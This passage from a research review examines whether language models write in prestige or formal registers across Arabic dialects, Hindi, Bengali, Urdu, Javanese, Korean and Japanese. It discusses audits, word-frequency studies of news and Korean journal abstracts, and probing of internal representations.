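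The ranking of the cities is harder to reconcile with prestige, because sentences from Aswan, in Upper Egypt, ranked above those from Alexandria and Cairo. The sentences in this comparison differ in more than one feature, and the Aswan versions may be closer to MSA, so the 134 matched sets are better evidence about the two dialects. Still, the result is a reason not to assume models rank Egyptian dialects by prestige in every kind of text.

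### Understanding a dialect and writing it

Some models understand dialect much better than they write it. In another test with ArabCulture-Dialogue, Al Kautsar and colleagues gave models a conversation and three possible replies, only one of which was culturally appropriate, so guessing would score 33.3%. GPT-5 chose correctly 94.3% of the time in MSA and 94.8% in dialect, and Hala-9B 77.9% in MSA and 73.3% in dialect. But when Hala-9B had to write a reply in a named dialect, GlotLID identified the reply as that dialect only 1.6% of the time.

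However, multiple-choice tests can exaggerate how well a model understands dialect, because the model may be able to answer from words it already knows from Modern Standard Arabic. An experiment in *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* suggests that this happens. It took the Egyptian questions from DialectalArabicMMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions in Arabic dialects, and changed one grammatical feature at a time to the Cairo form, the Sa'idi form or a meaningless form.

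| Model | Cairo form | Sa'idi form | Meaningless form |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jais-2-8B | 42.3% | 42.3% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6% | 34.1% | 33.7% |
| NileChat-4B | 43.1% | 41.4% | 41.4% |

Guessing would score 25% on this test. Even a meaningless form lowered the scores by less than two percentage points, so the models could evidently answer most of the questions without understanding the feature that changed. A small difference between the Cairo and Sa'idi scores therefore doesn't show that a model understands both dialects equally well.

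The differences grew when the researchers changed two or more features at once. Across this benchmark and two others, accuracy was then 0.8 to 3.9 points lower with Sa'idi forms than with Cairo forms. Only Jais-2-8B did significantly worse with Sa'idi forms on nearly all the tests.

The study also reports a much larger effect, but most of it came from NileChat-4B changing its answers after any small edit. When one feature changed from the Cairo form to the Sa'idi form, the model got wrong about 35% of the DialectalArabicMMLU questions it had previously got right. When the feature changed from Sa'idi to Cairo, it lost about 32% of its correct answers. Only the difference between the two figures could be due to the dialect.

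### Formal Hindi, Bengali and Marathi

The most direct complaint about Sanskritized Hindi comes from *The Invisible Gap*, a study from November 2026 of Hindi, Telugu and Kannada written in Latin letters. Many Indians type this way in casual messages. The researchers gave four models 142 exchanges in English and had them rewrite both the question and the answer. One native speaker of each language then rated 24 of the rewritten answers, or 72 in all. These are the average ratings across the three languages:

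| Model (*The Invisible Gap*) | Naturalness (out of 3) | Suitable register (out of 2) | Total (out of 12) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.49 | 1.94 | 10.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.05 | 1.73 | 9.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.89 | 1.70 | 8.91 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.76 | 1.04 | 4.48 |

The raters described answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash as too formal in all three languages. The researchers criticise its Hindi in particular for Sanskrit words that nobody would use in a casual message, such as *saanskritik mahatva* ("cultural significance") and *adhikar hota hai* ("there is a right"). An English answer that mentions cultural significance is already fairly formal, so the source text may be part of the problem. But the prompt told the models to mix in English where that made the answer easier to read, so Gemini could have kept the English word "cultural", as many Hindi speakers would, instead of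 using a Sanskrit one.

Gemini's ratings differ less from the other models' than these examples suggest. Its average register score was only 0.03 below Claude Opus 4.8's. The researchers also describe Claude's prose as the most natural, but the native speakers rated GPT-5.5 clearly higher for naturalness. It is safer to conclude that GPT-5.5 read the most naturally and that Claude read somewhat more naturally than Gemini.

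Even that conclusion depends on only about 18 answers per model, or six in each language, and the researchers deliberately included many that they suspected of being faulty. They also gave examples of Sanskritized words in Gemini's Hindi but no count, so we don't know how often such words occurred. Gemini 2.5 Flash was already old when the study came out, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

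The study also had Claude Opus 4.8 score the answers, and its scores differed from the native speakers' scores by about 4 points out of 12 on average. In one case, Claude gave a Gemini answer 10.4 points and the native speaker gave the same answer 3. The scores covered grammar and stray foreign letters as well as register, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement was about formality. But developers who rely on AI judges for preference data in these languages could easily reward answers that native speakers dislike.

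In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 rewrite English trivia questions as code-switched text, which mixes English with another language. In each language, native speakers rated four versions of 100 questions. Hindi and Bengali had one annotator each, and Marathi had two.

The Hindi annotator found many of the results more refined than the English originals. Yet the versions that followed Hindi grammar averaged 4.93 out of 5 for naturalness in Devanagari and 4.54 in Latin letters, so refined Hindi did not seem unnatural to the annotator, at least in a trivia question. "Refined" also need not mean Sanskritized. In a question about a publication date, one version used the tatsama *prakāshit* ("published") and another kept the English verb *publish*, and the annotator gave both 5 for naturalness.

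The comments on Bengali point more clearly to a high register. The mixed sentences sometimes sounded unnatural, partly because GPT-5.2 often used bookish constructions that people don't use in speech. Short sentences in Latin letters were often close to everyday Bengali, but longer and more complex ones were less natural. The Marathi annotators also found that text in Devanagari followed the norms of formal writing and was sometimes too stiff for informal use.

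Both studies have the same weakness as evidence about register. The models were rewriting English text, and translations by people and models alike often sound bookish because they follow the structure of the original. A model that writes stiff Bengali when it rewrites a trivia question may write more casually when a Bengali speaker asks what to cook.

### Urdu: Persianized words and Punjabi

*Multilingual in Name Only?* (Adeeba, Khan and colleagues, 2026) audits Urdu output in detail but does not measure how often the models used rare Perso-Arabic words. In November 2025, the researchers asked GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 to write a 2,000-word story set in Pakistan for each of 31 titles, which produced 93 stories. A native speaker labelled the errors in every story, and four others checked 60 of them, with good agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect).

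The labels covered grammar, spelling, contradictions, cultural mistakes and foreign scripts, but not excessively Persian vocabulary. Adeeba and colleagues based the labels on problems they had noticed in a sample of the stories, so they apparently did not see Persianized wording as a common fault. This is only weak evidence that the models avoided it, because literary Urdu uses many Persian words, and a reader might not object if a short story had more of them than a human author would use.

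The one register problem that Adeeba and colleagues describe is a shift away from the more prestigious language. Characters in some of DeepSeek's stories switched from Urdu to Punjabi, which many Pakistanis speak at home but has less prestige than Urdu in schools and offices. The annotators counted this as an error because the prompt had asked for Urdu, though a human author might have villagers speak Punjabi to make a story more realistic. Either way, a model that always favoured the most prestigious variety would not make this switch.

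A few words suggest that models can be too formal in Urdu. DeepSeek called a school parents' evening *wāldain mīting*, which combines the Urdu word for "parents" with the English "meeting". Pakistanis normally use the English initials, *pī tī em*. In the study by Winata and colleagues, one of GPT-5.2's mixed sentences called a linguist *maahir-e-lisaaniyaat* ("expert in linguistics"), with the Persian linking vowel typical of formal Urdu. Other versions of the same question kept the English word "linguist", and the annotator rated them as much more natural. However, the sentence with the Persian phrase also forced Urdu words into English grammar, which alone could explain its low rating.

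These examples show that Persianized wording occurs but not how often, because neither study counted it.

### Javanese: when the casual register has more text

Javanese is a useful comparison because its high register is not the one that people write most online. Speakers use Krama, the formal register, with parents, bosses and sometimes strangers, and Ngoko with friends. The two differ even in basic words, such as *kula* and *aku* for "me". For *LORAXBENCH*, Aji and Cohn (2025) had professional translators put the same test questions into both registers, and into the formal and casual registers of Sundanese and Madurese, two other languages of Indonesia.

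Aji and Cohn tested models including Gemini 1.5 and 2.5, Gemma 2 and 3, Qwen 2.5 and several built for Indonesia or Southeast Asia. The tasks included reading comprehension, reasoning, translation into Indonesian and questions about culture. Every model did better in Ngoko than in Krama on every task. They explain this by noting that Ngoko is the everyday variety and more of it is available as training data. Even the Javanese Wikipedia is mostly in Ngoko, whereas an Arabic encyclopaedia would be in MSA.

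The result contradicts any general rule that models are better at a language's prestige register. It fits the idea that they are better at whichever register has more text, which also predicts an advantage for MSA in Arabic. Together, the two cases suggest that the quantity of text is a better explanation than prestige for what models can do.

Unlike in Javanese, neither register had a consistent advantage in Sundanese or Madurese. Aji and Cohn suggest that speakers of these languages use their formal registers more often than Javanese speakers do, including online. But they also note that the Sundanese Wikipedia is in a casual register, so Wikipedia's register alone can't explain the difference. Shared vocabulary doesn't fully explain it either. In the test questions, about 59% of the distinct words in formal Javanese also occurred in the casual version, compared with 71% for Sundanese and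 50% for Madurese. If differences in vocabulary caused the gap between registers, Madurese should have shown the clearest gap.

The study tested understanding, so it doesn't show which register the models would write in. A model could understand Ngoko better and still address users in Krama, especially if its training rewarded politeness towards strangers. Krama also expresses respect for the listener, which makes it closer to Japanese polite forms than to Sanskritized Hindi. Javanese speakers might find some Krama from a chatbot appropriate or awkward, and their reaction would affect what counts as too formal.

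### Why an audit cannot identify the cause

None of these audits can identify which stage of training made a model too formal. For example, Google doesn't release intermediate versions of Gemini, so outsiders can't test at which stage Gemini 2.5 Flash started using Sanskrit words.

Comparing models from different companies doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning. GPT-5.5 got better ratings for register than Gemini, but the two models differ in their pretraining text, example replies and preference data, and any of these could account for the difference.

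Some patterns that seem to come from raters already exist in base models, such as BLOOM's preference for MSA. Choudhary, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Model Human Linguistic Variation?*, found a similar case in Hindi. Hindi speakers can often choose between a Hindi verb and an English one followed by *karnā* ("to do"), so "to dance" is either *nāchnā* or *dance karnā*. The researchers asked 14 native speakers which version they preferred for 30 pairs of verbs, then compared the answers with the probabilities seven base models gave to the same kinds of sentences.

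The speakers clearly preferred the Hindi verb for 13 pairs and the English verb for three, including "kiss". For the other 14, they had no clear preference or disagreed with one another. The Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models favoured the Hindi verb for between 23 and 26 of the 30 pairs. They had this tendency before any rater was involved, so if an assistant built on one of them avoids English verbs, that does not show that its raters preferred purer Hindi. The Indian model Sarvam-1, however, favoured the English verb for 20 pairs. Most of the Hindi verbs were everyday words, so the experiment concerns mixing with English, not Sanskritized vocabulary.

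An audit also can't show whether the latest training made a model more or less formal. The preprint *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* reports fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on conversations from its collection, without any preference data. The share of the model's replies that GlotLID identified as the right dialect rose from 6.4% to 12.7%. Somebody who tested only the fine-tuned model would find that it missed the requested dialect about seven times out of eight, and might wrongly conclude that this training had pushed it away from dialect.

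## Word counts in Japanese, Korean and news text

Word counts can cover far more text than the annotators in an audit can read. Researchers compare either model text with human text of the same kind, or published writing from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The clearest sign of a shift towards a prestige register comes from Korean journal abstracts, where formal words, most of Chinese origin, have become much more common since 2024 and many plainer words have become rare. Current models use many of these formal words too. News text in 34 languages favours some of the same meanings, but this pattern is harder to connect with prestige. The Japanese studies have measured spelling and vocabulary size, but not the balance of kango (words of Chinese origin) and wago (native words).

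### Half-sentences finished by people and by a model

In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) took up to 100,000 sentences per language from online news of 2020 and 2021. Juzek cut each sentence near the middle, had GPT-4.1-mini continue the first half, and compared the result with the journalist's original. Both versions start with the same words, so they match unusually well in topic and genre.

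For each word, Juzek counted how many continuations contained it within a window of 12 tokens. The log prevalence ratio compares the model's count with the human one. Adding half an occurrence to each count avoids dividing by zero:

log prevalence ratio = ln[(model count + 0.5) ÷ (human count + 0.5)]

This short form works when the numbers of human and model continuations are equal. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 16 human continuations and 5,180 model continuations, or roughly one in 20 of the model's. The ratio is 5,180.5 ÷ 16.5, or about 314, and its natural logarithm is 5.75.

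"Additionally" ranked even higher, with a score of 6.74. The model used it 421 times and people never used it. A single human use would have lowered its score to 5.64, below "emphasize". The order at the top of such a list is therefore unreliable for words that people hardly used, although the model clearly overused both words.

Some of the overuse probably comes from the task. A journalist knows what the minister announced or how many people were hurt, but the model has to invent an ending to the sentence, and a safe one is that officials emphasized the importance of something. So the ratio does not show that the model would choose "emphasize" over "say" if it had the journalist's facts.

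### Shared meanings and learned words

Juzek looked through the 200 highest-ranked content words in each language for recurring ideas. Verbs meaning "emphasize", "stress" or "highlight" appeared in the lists for 24 of the 34 languages, nouns for importance, significance or priority in 20, and adjectives such as "innovative" in 18.

A second test used a program that scores how similar words are in meaning, even across languages. For each of the 20 highest-ranked English words, Juzek found the closest match among the top 200 words of every other language. The average similarity was 0.730, compared with 0.668 for random English words of the same types. The difference is modest but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006).

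The pattern is best established for European languages, which make up 19 of the 24 with an "emphasize" verb. Hindi is not in that group, and Japanese and Korean are not in any of the three groups. Software may partly explain these absences, since Juzek warns that automatic analysis is less certain for scripts without spaces and for languages with many word endings.

Many of the recurring words are not scholarly vocabulary. German *hervorheben* and Finnish *korostaa*, both in the "emphasize" group, are ordinary native verbs. The model seems to emphasize things more often than journalists do, whether a language's word for it is scholarly or ordinary.

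The examples from Hindi and Arabic are too few to test for a prestige register. Juzek does not classify words by origin, but both Hindi examples in the article, *prāthmiktā* ("priority") and *samagra* ("comprehensive"), are tatsamas (Sanskrit loanwords). *Prāthmiktā* is a normal word in Hindi news, though, and a model that wrote about priorities more often would use it more often without any preference for Sanskrit. Only a comparison with everyday synonyms could separate the two explanations. One of the Arabic examples, *ahammiyya* ("importance"), is common in both dialect and MSA. News is written in MSA anyway, so the Arabic list could not show whether a model prefers MSA to dialect.

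Some entries do not reflect real preferences. The Spanish top ten includes *empresas* ("companies") and *estudios* ("studies"), each with a human count of zero. Spanish journalists do use these words, so the software probably reduced the plurals to singulars in the human text but sometimes failed to do so in the model's.

The lists also depend on the model. The rankings from GPT-4.1-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku had a correlation of 0.85, but the correlation with Google's Gemini was only 0.46. Correlations between different versions of GPT were 0.86 or higher. Other chatbots therefore don't necessarily overuse the same words as GPT.

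### News writing after ChatGPT

Juzek then compared how often the 20 highest-ranked words in each language appeared in news from 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. These words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages, with an average change of +15.1%. Words that had been about equally common in human and model text fell by 4.5% on average. In English news, "emphasize" rose from 17.9 to 25.7 occurrences per million words.

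The largest increases were in Romanian (89%) and German (71%), and the largest decreases were in Persian (−33%), Japanese (−30%) and Korean (−22%). The changes were statistically significant in every language, but in a collection of billions of words even a trivial change is significant. The mix of news sites also varied from year to year, and the collection does not record which site a sentence came from. A decline in the words could therefore result from a change in the mix of sites rather than in how journalists write.

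Juzek used longer records to track words for emphasis, importance and care, such as Hindi *samagra*, in ten languages from 2012. On average, use of these words was fairly steady until 2022 and then rose considerably. This makes a connection with chatbots more plausible but does not show that news has become more formal. More frequent use of "innovative", for example, could reflect more stories about technology.

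### Excess vocabulary and its placebo checks

Korean is a better test, because many formal Sino-Korean words compete with plainer native ones. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, examined 398,296 abstracts that 2,282 journals published between 2018 and August 2026. The main comparison used the 1,853 journals with enough abstracts both before and after ChatGPT's release, and at most 40,000 abstracts per year.

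The method measures excess vocabulary, the amount by which a word's use exceeds its earlier trend. Kobak and colleagues developed it for English biomedical abstracts. For each word, Lee calculated the share of abstracts containing it in each year from 2018 to 2022, fitted a straight line to the five values and extended the line to later years.

The verb *sisahada* ("suggest" or "imply") appeared in 4.3% of abstracts in 2018 and 4.6% in 2022. The line predicts 5.3% for 2026, but the actual share was 21.4%, an excess of 16.1 percentage points and about four times the predicted share. Lee's software grouped all the inflected forms of a verb together, which matters in Korean because one verb can take many endings.

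A straight-line projection can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to AI. Lee checked for this with placebo tests, which apply the same calculation to years before ChatGPT, when the excess should be close to zero. In an early test, "conclusion and suggestions" was 33 times as common as expected because some journals had started putting headings in their abstracts. After Lee removed the headings, no style word exceeded its expected share by more than 0.7 points in 2022.

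Prediction errors grow the further ahead the trend is extended. Lee used 2017 and 2018 to predict 2022, which is as far ahead as the prediction for 2026. The largest excess over the prediction was 6.3 points, for *gatda* ("be the same"), a very common word. Among words at least 1.5 times as common as predicted, the largest excess was 2.2 points. The excess for *sisahada* is about seven times that. Lee had no earlier data to test a four-year prediction based on five years of abstracts, but the margin is large enough that this should not matter much.

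### Formal words rose and plain words fell

The table shows the percentage of abstracts that contained each word.

| Word (Lee) | Origin | 2018 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *sisahada* ("suggest") | Chinese | 4.3 | 4.6 | 7.1 | 13.0 | 21.4 | 5.3 |
| *hwagindoeda* ("be confirmed") | Chinese | 5.2 | 6.2 | 8.0 | 12.3 | 21.5 | 7.4 |
| *gyumyeonghada* ("elucidate") | Chinese | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
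| *neomda* ("go beyond") | Native | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 8.2 | 12.2 | 3.0 |
| *araboda* ("look into") | Native | 7.2 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 5.7 |
| *manta* ("be many") | Native | 14.3 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 8.1 | 4.5 | 12.2 |
| *jinhaenghada* ("carry out") | Chinese | 6.0 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 11.7 |

The frequencies of the Korean words showed nothing unusual in 2023. They began to change in the second half of 2024, changed rapidly throughout 2025 and levelled off in spring 2026. Among journals with at least 20 abstracts in both periods, *sisahada* became more common in 91% and *araboda* became less common in 88%.

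To summarize the shift, Lee added up the shares of 12 academic verbs of Chinese origin. An average abstract contained 0.40 of them in 2022 and 1.11 in 2026. The total for ten native expressions fell from about 1.1 per abstract to 0.80 over the same period. These totals exaggerate the contrast because most of the 12 verbs were already known to have risen. They also do not measure the change in the overall share of Sino-Korean vocabulary.

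Lee does not label the words in the longer lists by origin, but 28 of the 30 with the largest increases are Sino-Korean, as are 7 of the 15 with the steepest declines. The Sino-Korean words that declined include plain ones such as *yeonguhada* ("study") and *sogaehada* ("introduce"), while the native verb *boyeojuda* ("show") became more common. The change is therefore better described as a move towards formal academic wording than as a general replacement of native words by Sino-Korean ones.

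A change in what researchers study could also affect vocabulary. Lee tested this by pairing abstracts from 2026 with older abstracts from the same journal, chosen for having the most similar titles. Of the 2026 abstracts, 60.1% contained at least one of 47 words that had become more common, compared with 26.0% of the older ones. Most of the paired titles were not very similar, so the comparison controls for the journal better than for the topic.

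Lee also had three language models classify these words as stylistic or not, and their classifications often differed. The share of abstracts with at least one of the 47 words was 33.0 percentage points above trend. For the 12 words that all three models classified as stylistic, the excess was 14.7 points. Some of this drop comes from using fewer words. Style must account for a substantial part of the change, but how much is uncertain.

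All of these abstracts were already formal. *Araboda* is only slightly colloquial, and *sisahada* was already a normal word in research. Because the change happened within a prestige register, it does not show whether a chatbot would use such vocabulary in everyday advice, such as what to have for dinner. The relative increase was largest in fields whose abstracts had used few of the rising words. Between 2019 and 2026, the share of abstracts with at least one of 11 such words rose from 13% to 52% in natural science and from 32% to 60% in the humanities.

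### What models write from the same titles

Lee generated 1,437 Korean abstracts to check whether models really favour the words that had risen. The five models were three from OpenAI, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and EXAONE 3.5, a Korean model that LG released in December 2024. In the most useful comparison, models wrote abstracts of roughly normal length from titles published in 2019, so the topics dated from before ChatGPT. These are the percentages of abstracts with each word:

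| Word (Lee) | People, 2019 | Published, 2026 | GPT-5.6-luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | EXAONE 3.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *sisahada* ("suggest") | 5 | 22 | 27 | 41 | 27 |
| *hwagindoeda* ("be confirmed") | 6 | 21 | 41 | 33 | 20 |
| *gyumyeonghada* ("elucidate") | 4 | 14 | 21 | 35 | 2 |
| *giyeohada* ("contribute") | 4 | 8 | 6 | 20 | 72 |
| *gujojeok* ("structural") | 3 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| *araboda* ("look into") | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
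| *salpyeoboda* ("take a look at") | 20 | 11 | 4 | 18 | 12 |

All three models used *sisahada* at least five times as often as people had in 2019, and none used *araboda*. This is good evidence that models write Korean abstracts more formally than people used to. But the models had only a title and had to invent the findings, much as GPT-4.1-mini had to invent endings for news sentences. That could have led them to make general statements about what the results suggest.

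In another experiment, Lee kept the content the same by giving models 100 real abstracts from 2019 and asking them to rewrite these "drafts" to the standard of a journal submission. *Sisahada* appeared in 9% of the originals, 23% of GPT-5.6-luna's versions and 27% of Claude's. *Araboda* fell from 9% to zero in both models' versions. The models raised the register even when someone else had supplied the findings, but the instruction invited this, so the result does not show that they would do so unasked.

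Lighter editing had a smaller effect. When Lee asked the OpenAI and Anthropic models to polish the text without changing its content, *sisahada* rose from 9% to between 10% and 16%. If authors had used chatbots only for such polishing, published abstracts should have changed less than they did. Authors may have asked for heavier rewriting, or used models that add such words more often than the ones Lee tested.

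The favourite words also changed between generations of models. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, used *giyeohada* in 77% of its shorter abstracts and EXAONE in 72%, but GPT-5.6-luna used it in 6%. The share of published abstracts containing the word rose to 11.9% in 2025 and fell to 7.8% in 2026. The older and newer favourites are both mostly Sino-Korean, which fits a general preference for formal vocabulary better than a preference for particular words, although five models is a small sample for comparing generations.

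### English habits or Korean formality?

The Korean shift might have occurred because models learned English habits and expressed them in Korean, or because they learned which Korean words make an abstract sound academic. Lee favours the second explanation because most of the Korean words that became more common are not translations of words that models favour in English, such as "delve", "intricate" and "showcase". Lee considers "emphasize" the only direct match.

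That understates how much the two languages have in common, because models seem to write some of the same things in both. Lee also analysed the English abstracts that most of the articles have. "Merely" appeared in 7.1% of them in 2026, when almost none would have contained it if the earlier trend had continued. In the Korean abstracts, a phrase meaning "beyond a mere X" rose from 0.12% in 2022 to 4.93% in 2026, which explains part of the increase in native *neomda*. "Findings" had the largest excess among the English words that Lee considered, while the Korean for "these results" and *sisahada* became more common in the Korean abstracts.

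The English abstracts began to change in 2023, about a year before the Korean ones. Authors may have started using chatbots for English first, either because they found English harder to write or because the models wrote it better than Korean. But the Korean abstracts would also have changed later if a habit had spread to them from English, so the delay does not show which explanation is right.

Lee also checked whether the Korean shift depended on the English abstract of the same article. In 2026, 67% of articles whose English abstract had typical AI words also had at least one of the 47 rising Korean words. So did 47% of articles without the English words, compared with about 25% before 2023. Lee takes this as evidence that the Korean change is partly independent of the English abstracts.

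However, a model can write an English abstract without using any of the listed English words. Lee used the output of three models to estimate how often this happens. Correcting for it lowers the 47% figure to 21%, 26% or 45%, depending on the model. Lee concludes that a smaller Korean shift remains in every case. But 21% and 26% are close to or below the 25% from before ChatGPT, so they imply little or no shift in articles whose English a model did not write. This comparison therefore cannot show that the Korean change is independent.

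Direct translation is a less likely explanation. When models translated English abstracts from 2019 into Korean, *sisahada* appeared in only 8% to 12% of the translations. GPT-5.6-luna and Claude also used *e uihae*, a Korean equivalent of "by", in 11% and 13% of their translations. Widespread translation from English should therefore have raised the share of published abstracts containing *e uihae*, but it fell from 7.9% in 2019 to 5.7% in 2026. However, Lee's test used English abstracts written by people. Translating a model-written abstract that repeatedly uses "these findings suggest" might produce *sisahada* more often.

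The most plausible account combines the two explanations. English-heavy training may have led models to stress what findings mean, and Korean academic writing may have led them to use *sisahada* to do it. But stating implications does not require avoiding *araboda*, so the decline of plain words is the stronger evidence of a register preference.

Lee's smaller Vietnamese sample suggests that a meaning shared across languages need not be expressed with a learned word. Vietnamese also has a large formal vocabulary of Chinese origin, but the verb with the largest relative increase was *nhấn mạnh* ("emphasize"), which combines everyday words for "press" and "strong". It appeared in 4.0% of abstracts in 2025, against an expected 0.4%. The evidence is weak because this excess of 3.7 percentage points was far below the 9.1 points that another word reached in the placebo test.

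### Model text or people copying models?

Published abstracts include both text that models wrote and text by people who have picked up models' habits. If models account for all of the excess in *sisahada*, they wrote or edited at least 16.1% of abstracts in 2026. The method counts a word only once per abstract, so each extra occurrence is in a different abstract. With the set of 47 words, which Lee selected in half of the journals and counted in the other half, this minimum rises to 33.0%.

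The rising and falling words increasingly appear in different abstracts. In 2019, *salpyeoboda* ("take a look at") was about equally common in abstracts with and without the main rising words. By 2026, it appeared in 7.3% of abstracts with those words and 12.7% of abstracts without them. This suggests that the style of a whole abstract changes at once. A chatbot could cause that, but so could an author who has adopted the new style.

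The increase in *gujojeok* ("structural") is harder to attribute to models. The share of published abstracts containing it rose from 2.4% in 2022 to 15.1% in 2026, yet it appeared in no more than 6% of the abstracts in any of Lee's 16 model-written sets. Other models may use it more, or Korean researchers may have started using it more on their own. If people caused this increase, they may also have contributed to others, including those that match model output.

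AI-associated words rose in Korean abstracts but fell by 22% in Korean news. Lee points out that the news data ended in 2024, when the abstracts had only just begun to change, and that each study used words typical of its own genre. Journalists may also rely less on chatbots than researchers do. These differences explain why the words had not yet risen in the news, but not why they fell. A change in the mix of news sites is a more likely reason.

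### Japanese: spelling and vocabulary size

The Japanese studies do not measure the choice between kango and wago, but one of them tests a spelling norm. Japanese writers can spell many words in either kanji (Chinese characters) or hiragana (a script that represents sounds). For example, they can write *dekiru* ("can") as 出来る or できる. Both spellings represent the same native word, so changing the script does not change the share of kango.

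三浦 and 久保山 (Miura and Kuboyama, 2026), in *生成AIはWeb小説の文体に影響を及ぼしているのか？*, examined these choices in 187 web novels, totalling about 540 million characters, that began before ChatGPT's release and continued after it. For each novel's 50 most frequent words of certain types, they looked for a point after which the author's spelling changed by at least 30 percentage points and stayed that way. They found such a change in 136 novels, usually from kanji towards hiragana.

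This does not show that ChatGPT changed the novelists' spelling. The method searches up to 50 words per novel for a change at any point, including before ChatGPT's release, so it could find many ordinary changes of habit. 三浦 and 久保山 did not report how many changes the method would find in novels that ended before 2022. They describe the study as exploratory and leave the cause to future work.

They also had Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-120B continue one of the novels. The prompt for each chapter included a plot summary and the previous 20,000 characters. From the start, all four models used hiragana almost every time for *dekiru*, *itadaku* ("receive", humble) and *itasu* ("do", humble). The author had also shifted toward hiragana during the novel. The models differed in which hiragana they tended to put before a comma.

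三浦 and 久保山 suggest that the models agree on spelling because official guidelines cover it, while no such rules govern what comes before a comma. Japan's guidelines for government documents recommend hiragana for *dekiru*, and for *itadaku* when it is a helping verb. The models followed this standard rather than using the spelling with more Chinese characters, which may look more literary. Edited text probably contains more of the official spellings, so frequency could explain the same result. The test is also very small, with only one novel and three words.

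Takamura, Nagata and colleagues (2026) compared vocabulary on a much larger scale in *擬似均衡コーパスの構築と統計的性質*. They had models invent books to match the subjects and publication periods of those in the library section of a balanced Japanese corpus. For each book, the models made up a title, an author and a summary, then wrote a passage of about 3,900 characters. Each model-written collection had roughly as much text as the human one.

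| Source (高村 and colleagues) | Distinct words |
|---|---:|
| Published Japanese books | 265,684 |
| GPT-5 | 147,981 |
| Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B | 59,240 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57,317 |

All three models used far fewer rare words than human authors, although GPT-5 was much closer to the human level than the other two. GPT-4o mini also repeated itself across books. Many of its sentences began with *sono kotoba ni* ("at those words"), followed by a character's name and a warm or hopeful feeling. A higher sampling temperature increased its vocabulary to 294,731 words but also produced more sentences that were not in Japanese.

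A smaller vocabulary could mean fewer bookish kango, since many of them are rare. But names, slang and dialect words are often rare too, and losing those would make the text more uniform without making it less formal. The Korean abstracts also show that the same texts can have a smaller vocabulary by one count and a larger one by another. Lee found that abstracts written by GPT-5.6-luna contained more distinct words for their length than human ones. A model may avoid repeating words within each text but still use the same limited vocabulary across texts.

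Neither Japanese study compares the share of kango in human text with that in tuned models, and neither tests base models. The comparison would be fairly easy to make, since 三浦 and 久保山 already analysed their novels with UniDic, a dictionary that labels words by origin. A useful version would compare texts by a base model, its tuned version and people, all on the same topics and in the same genre. It should leave out nouns, as 蓮井 did.

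### The missing training stages

All the models in these studies had already been trained as assistants, so the results cannot show which stage of training produced their preferences. Juzek suggests several possible reasons why the same ideas recur across languages: models may receive the same post-training for each language, English dominates most pretraining data, and models represent words with similar meanings in similar ways whatever the language. The last two could affect a model before preference tuning begins.

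Lee leans towards tuning as the source of the Korean formal style, partly because of Juzek and Ward's earlier work on English. But neither Juzek and Ward's comparison of models nor their test of raters settled the question, and Lee's abstracts don't show which stage of training produces the style. A base model trained on Korean journals might already prefer *sisahada* to *araboda* when it continues an abstract, or SFT could introduce the preference.

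Juzek's method would be a good way to find out, because base models are built to continue unfinished text. Researchers could give the same half-sentences to an open model after pretraining, after SFT and after preference tuning, and calculate the ratios at each stage. With a model tuned on enough Korean, they could compare how often it used formal and everyday synonyms, such as *guiphada* and *sada* ("buy"), so that a model that wrote more about purchases would not appear more formal.

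## Studies of the models' internal representations

The most direct test of a model's internal representations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and choosing its next word, found no sign that it processes all Arabic as Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). If a model did, it might turn an Egyptian question into something close to MSA, work out the answer in that form, and never fully turn it back into Egyptian. Its default to MSA would then come from how pretraining had organized the model, and raters' preferences would matter less. Another study found that a model represents informality partly in the same way across languages, which could allow a preference learned from English comparisons to affect Hindi or Japanese.

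### Hidden representations and probes

A model processes text in a series of layers, usually a few dozen. At each layer, every token has a hidden representation, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. We can treat the list as the coordinates of a point. Words that the model handles similarly tend to be close together.

Researchers use probes to interpret a model's hidden representations. A simple probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a token, such as its dialect, from the token's hidden representation alone. If the classifier predicts dialect better than chance, the representation contains information about dialect. The model might not use that information, though, so a stronger test is to change the representation and check whether the output changes.

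The idea that models have a main internal language was first proposed about English. Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, describe earlier work in which Llama 2 seemed to work in English in its middle layers before translating back. Their own tests of two multilingual base models, BLOOM and mGPT, in nine languages found only weak signs of a dominant language.

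### Is MSA an internal hub?

*Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (October 2026) applied Shani and Basirat's method to MSA and the dialects of 25 Arab cities. The sentences came from MADAR, a collection of travel phrases with a version in each variety, so the varieties did not differ in topic. The researchers used 400 sentences per variety for BLOOM and mGPT, and 100 for Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and ArabianGPT, which was trained mainly on Arabic text.

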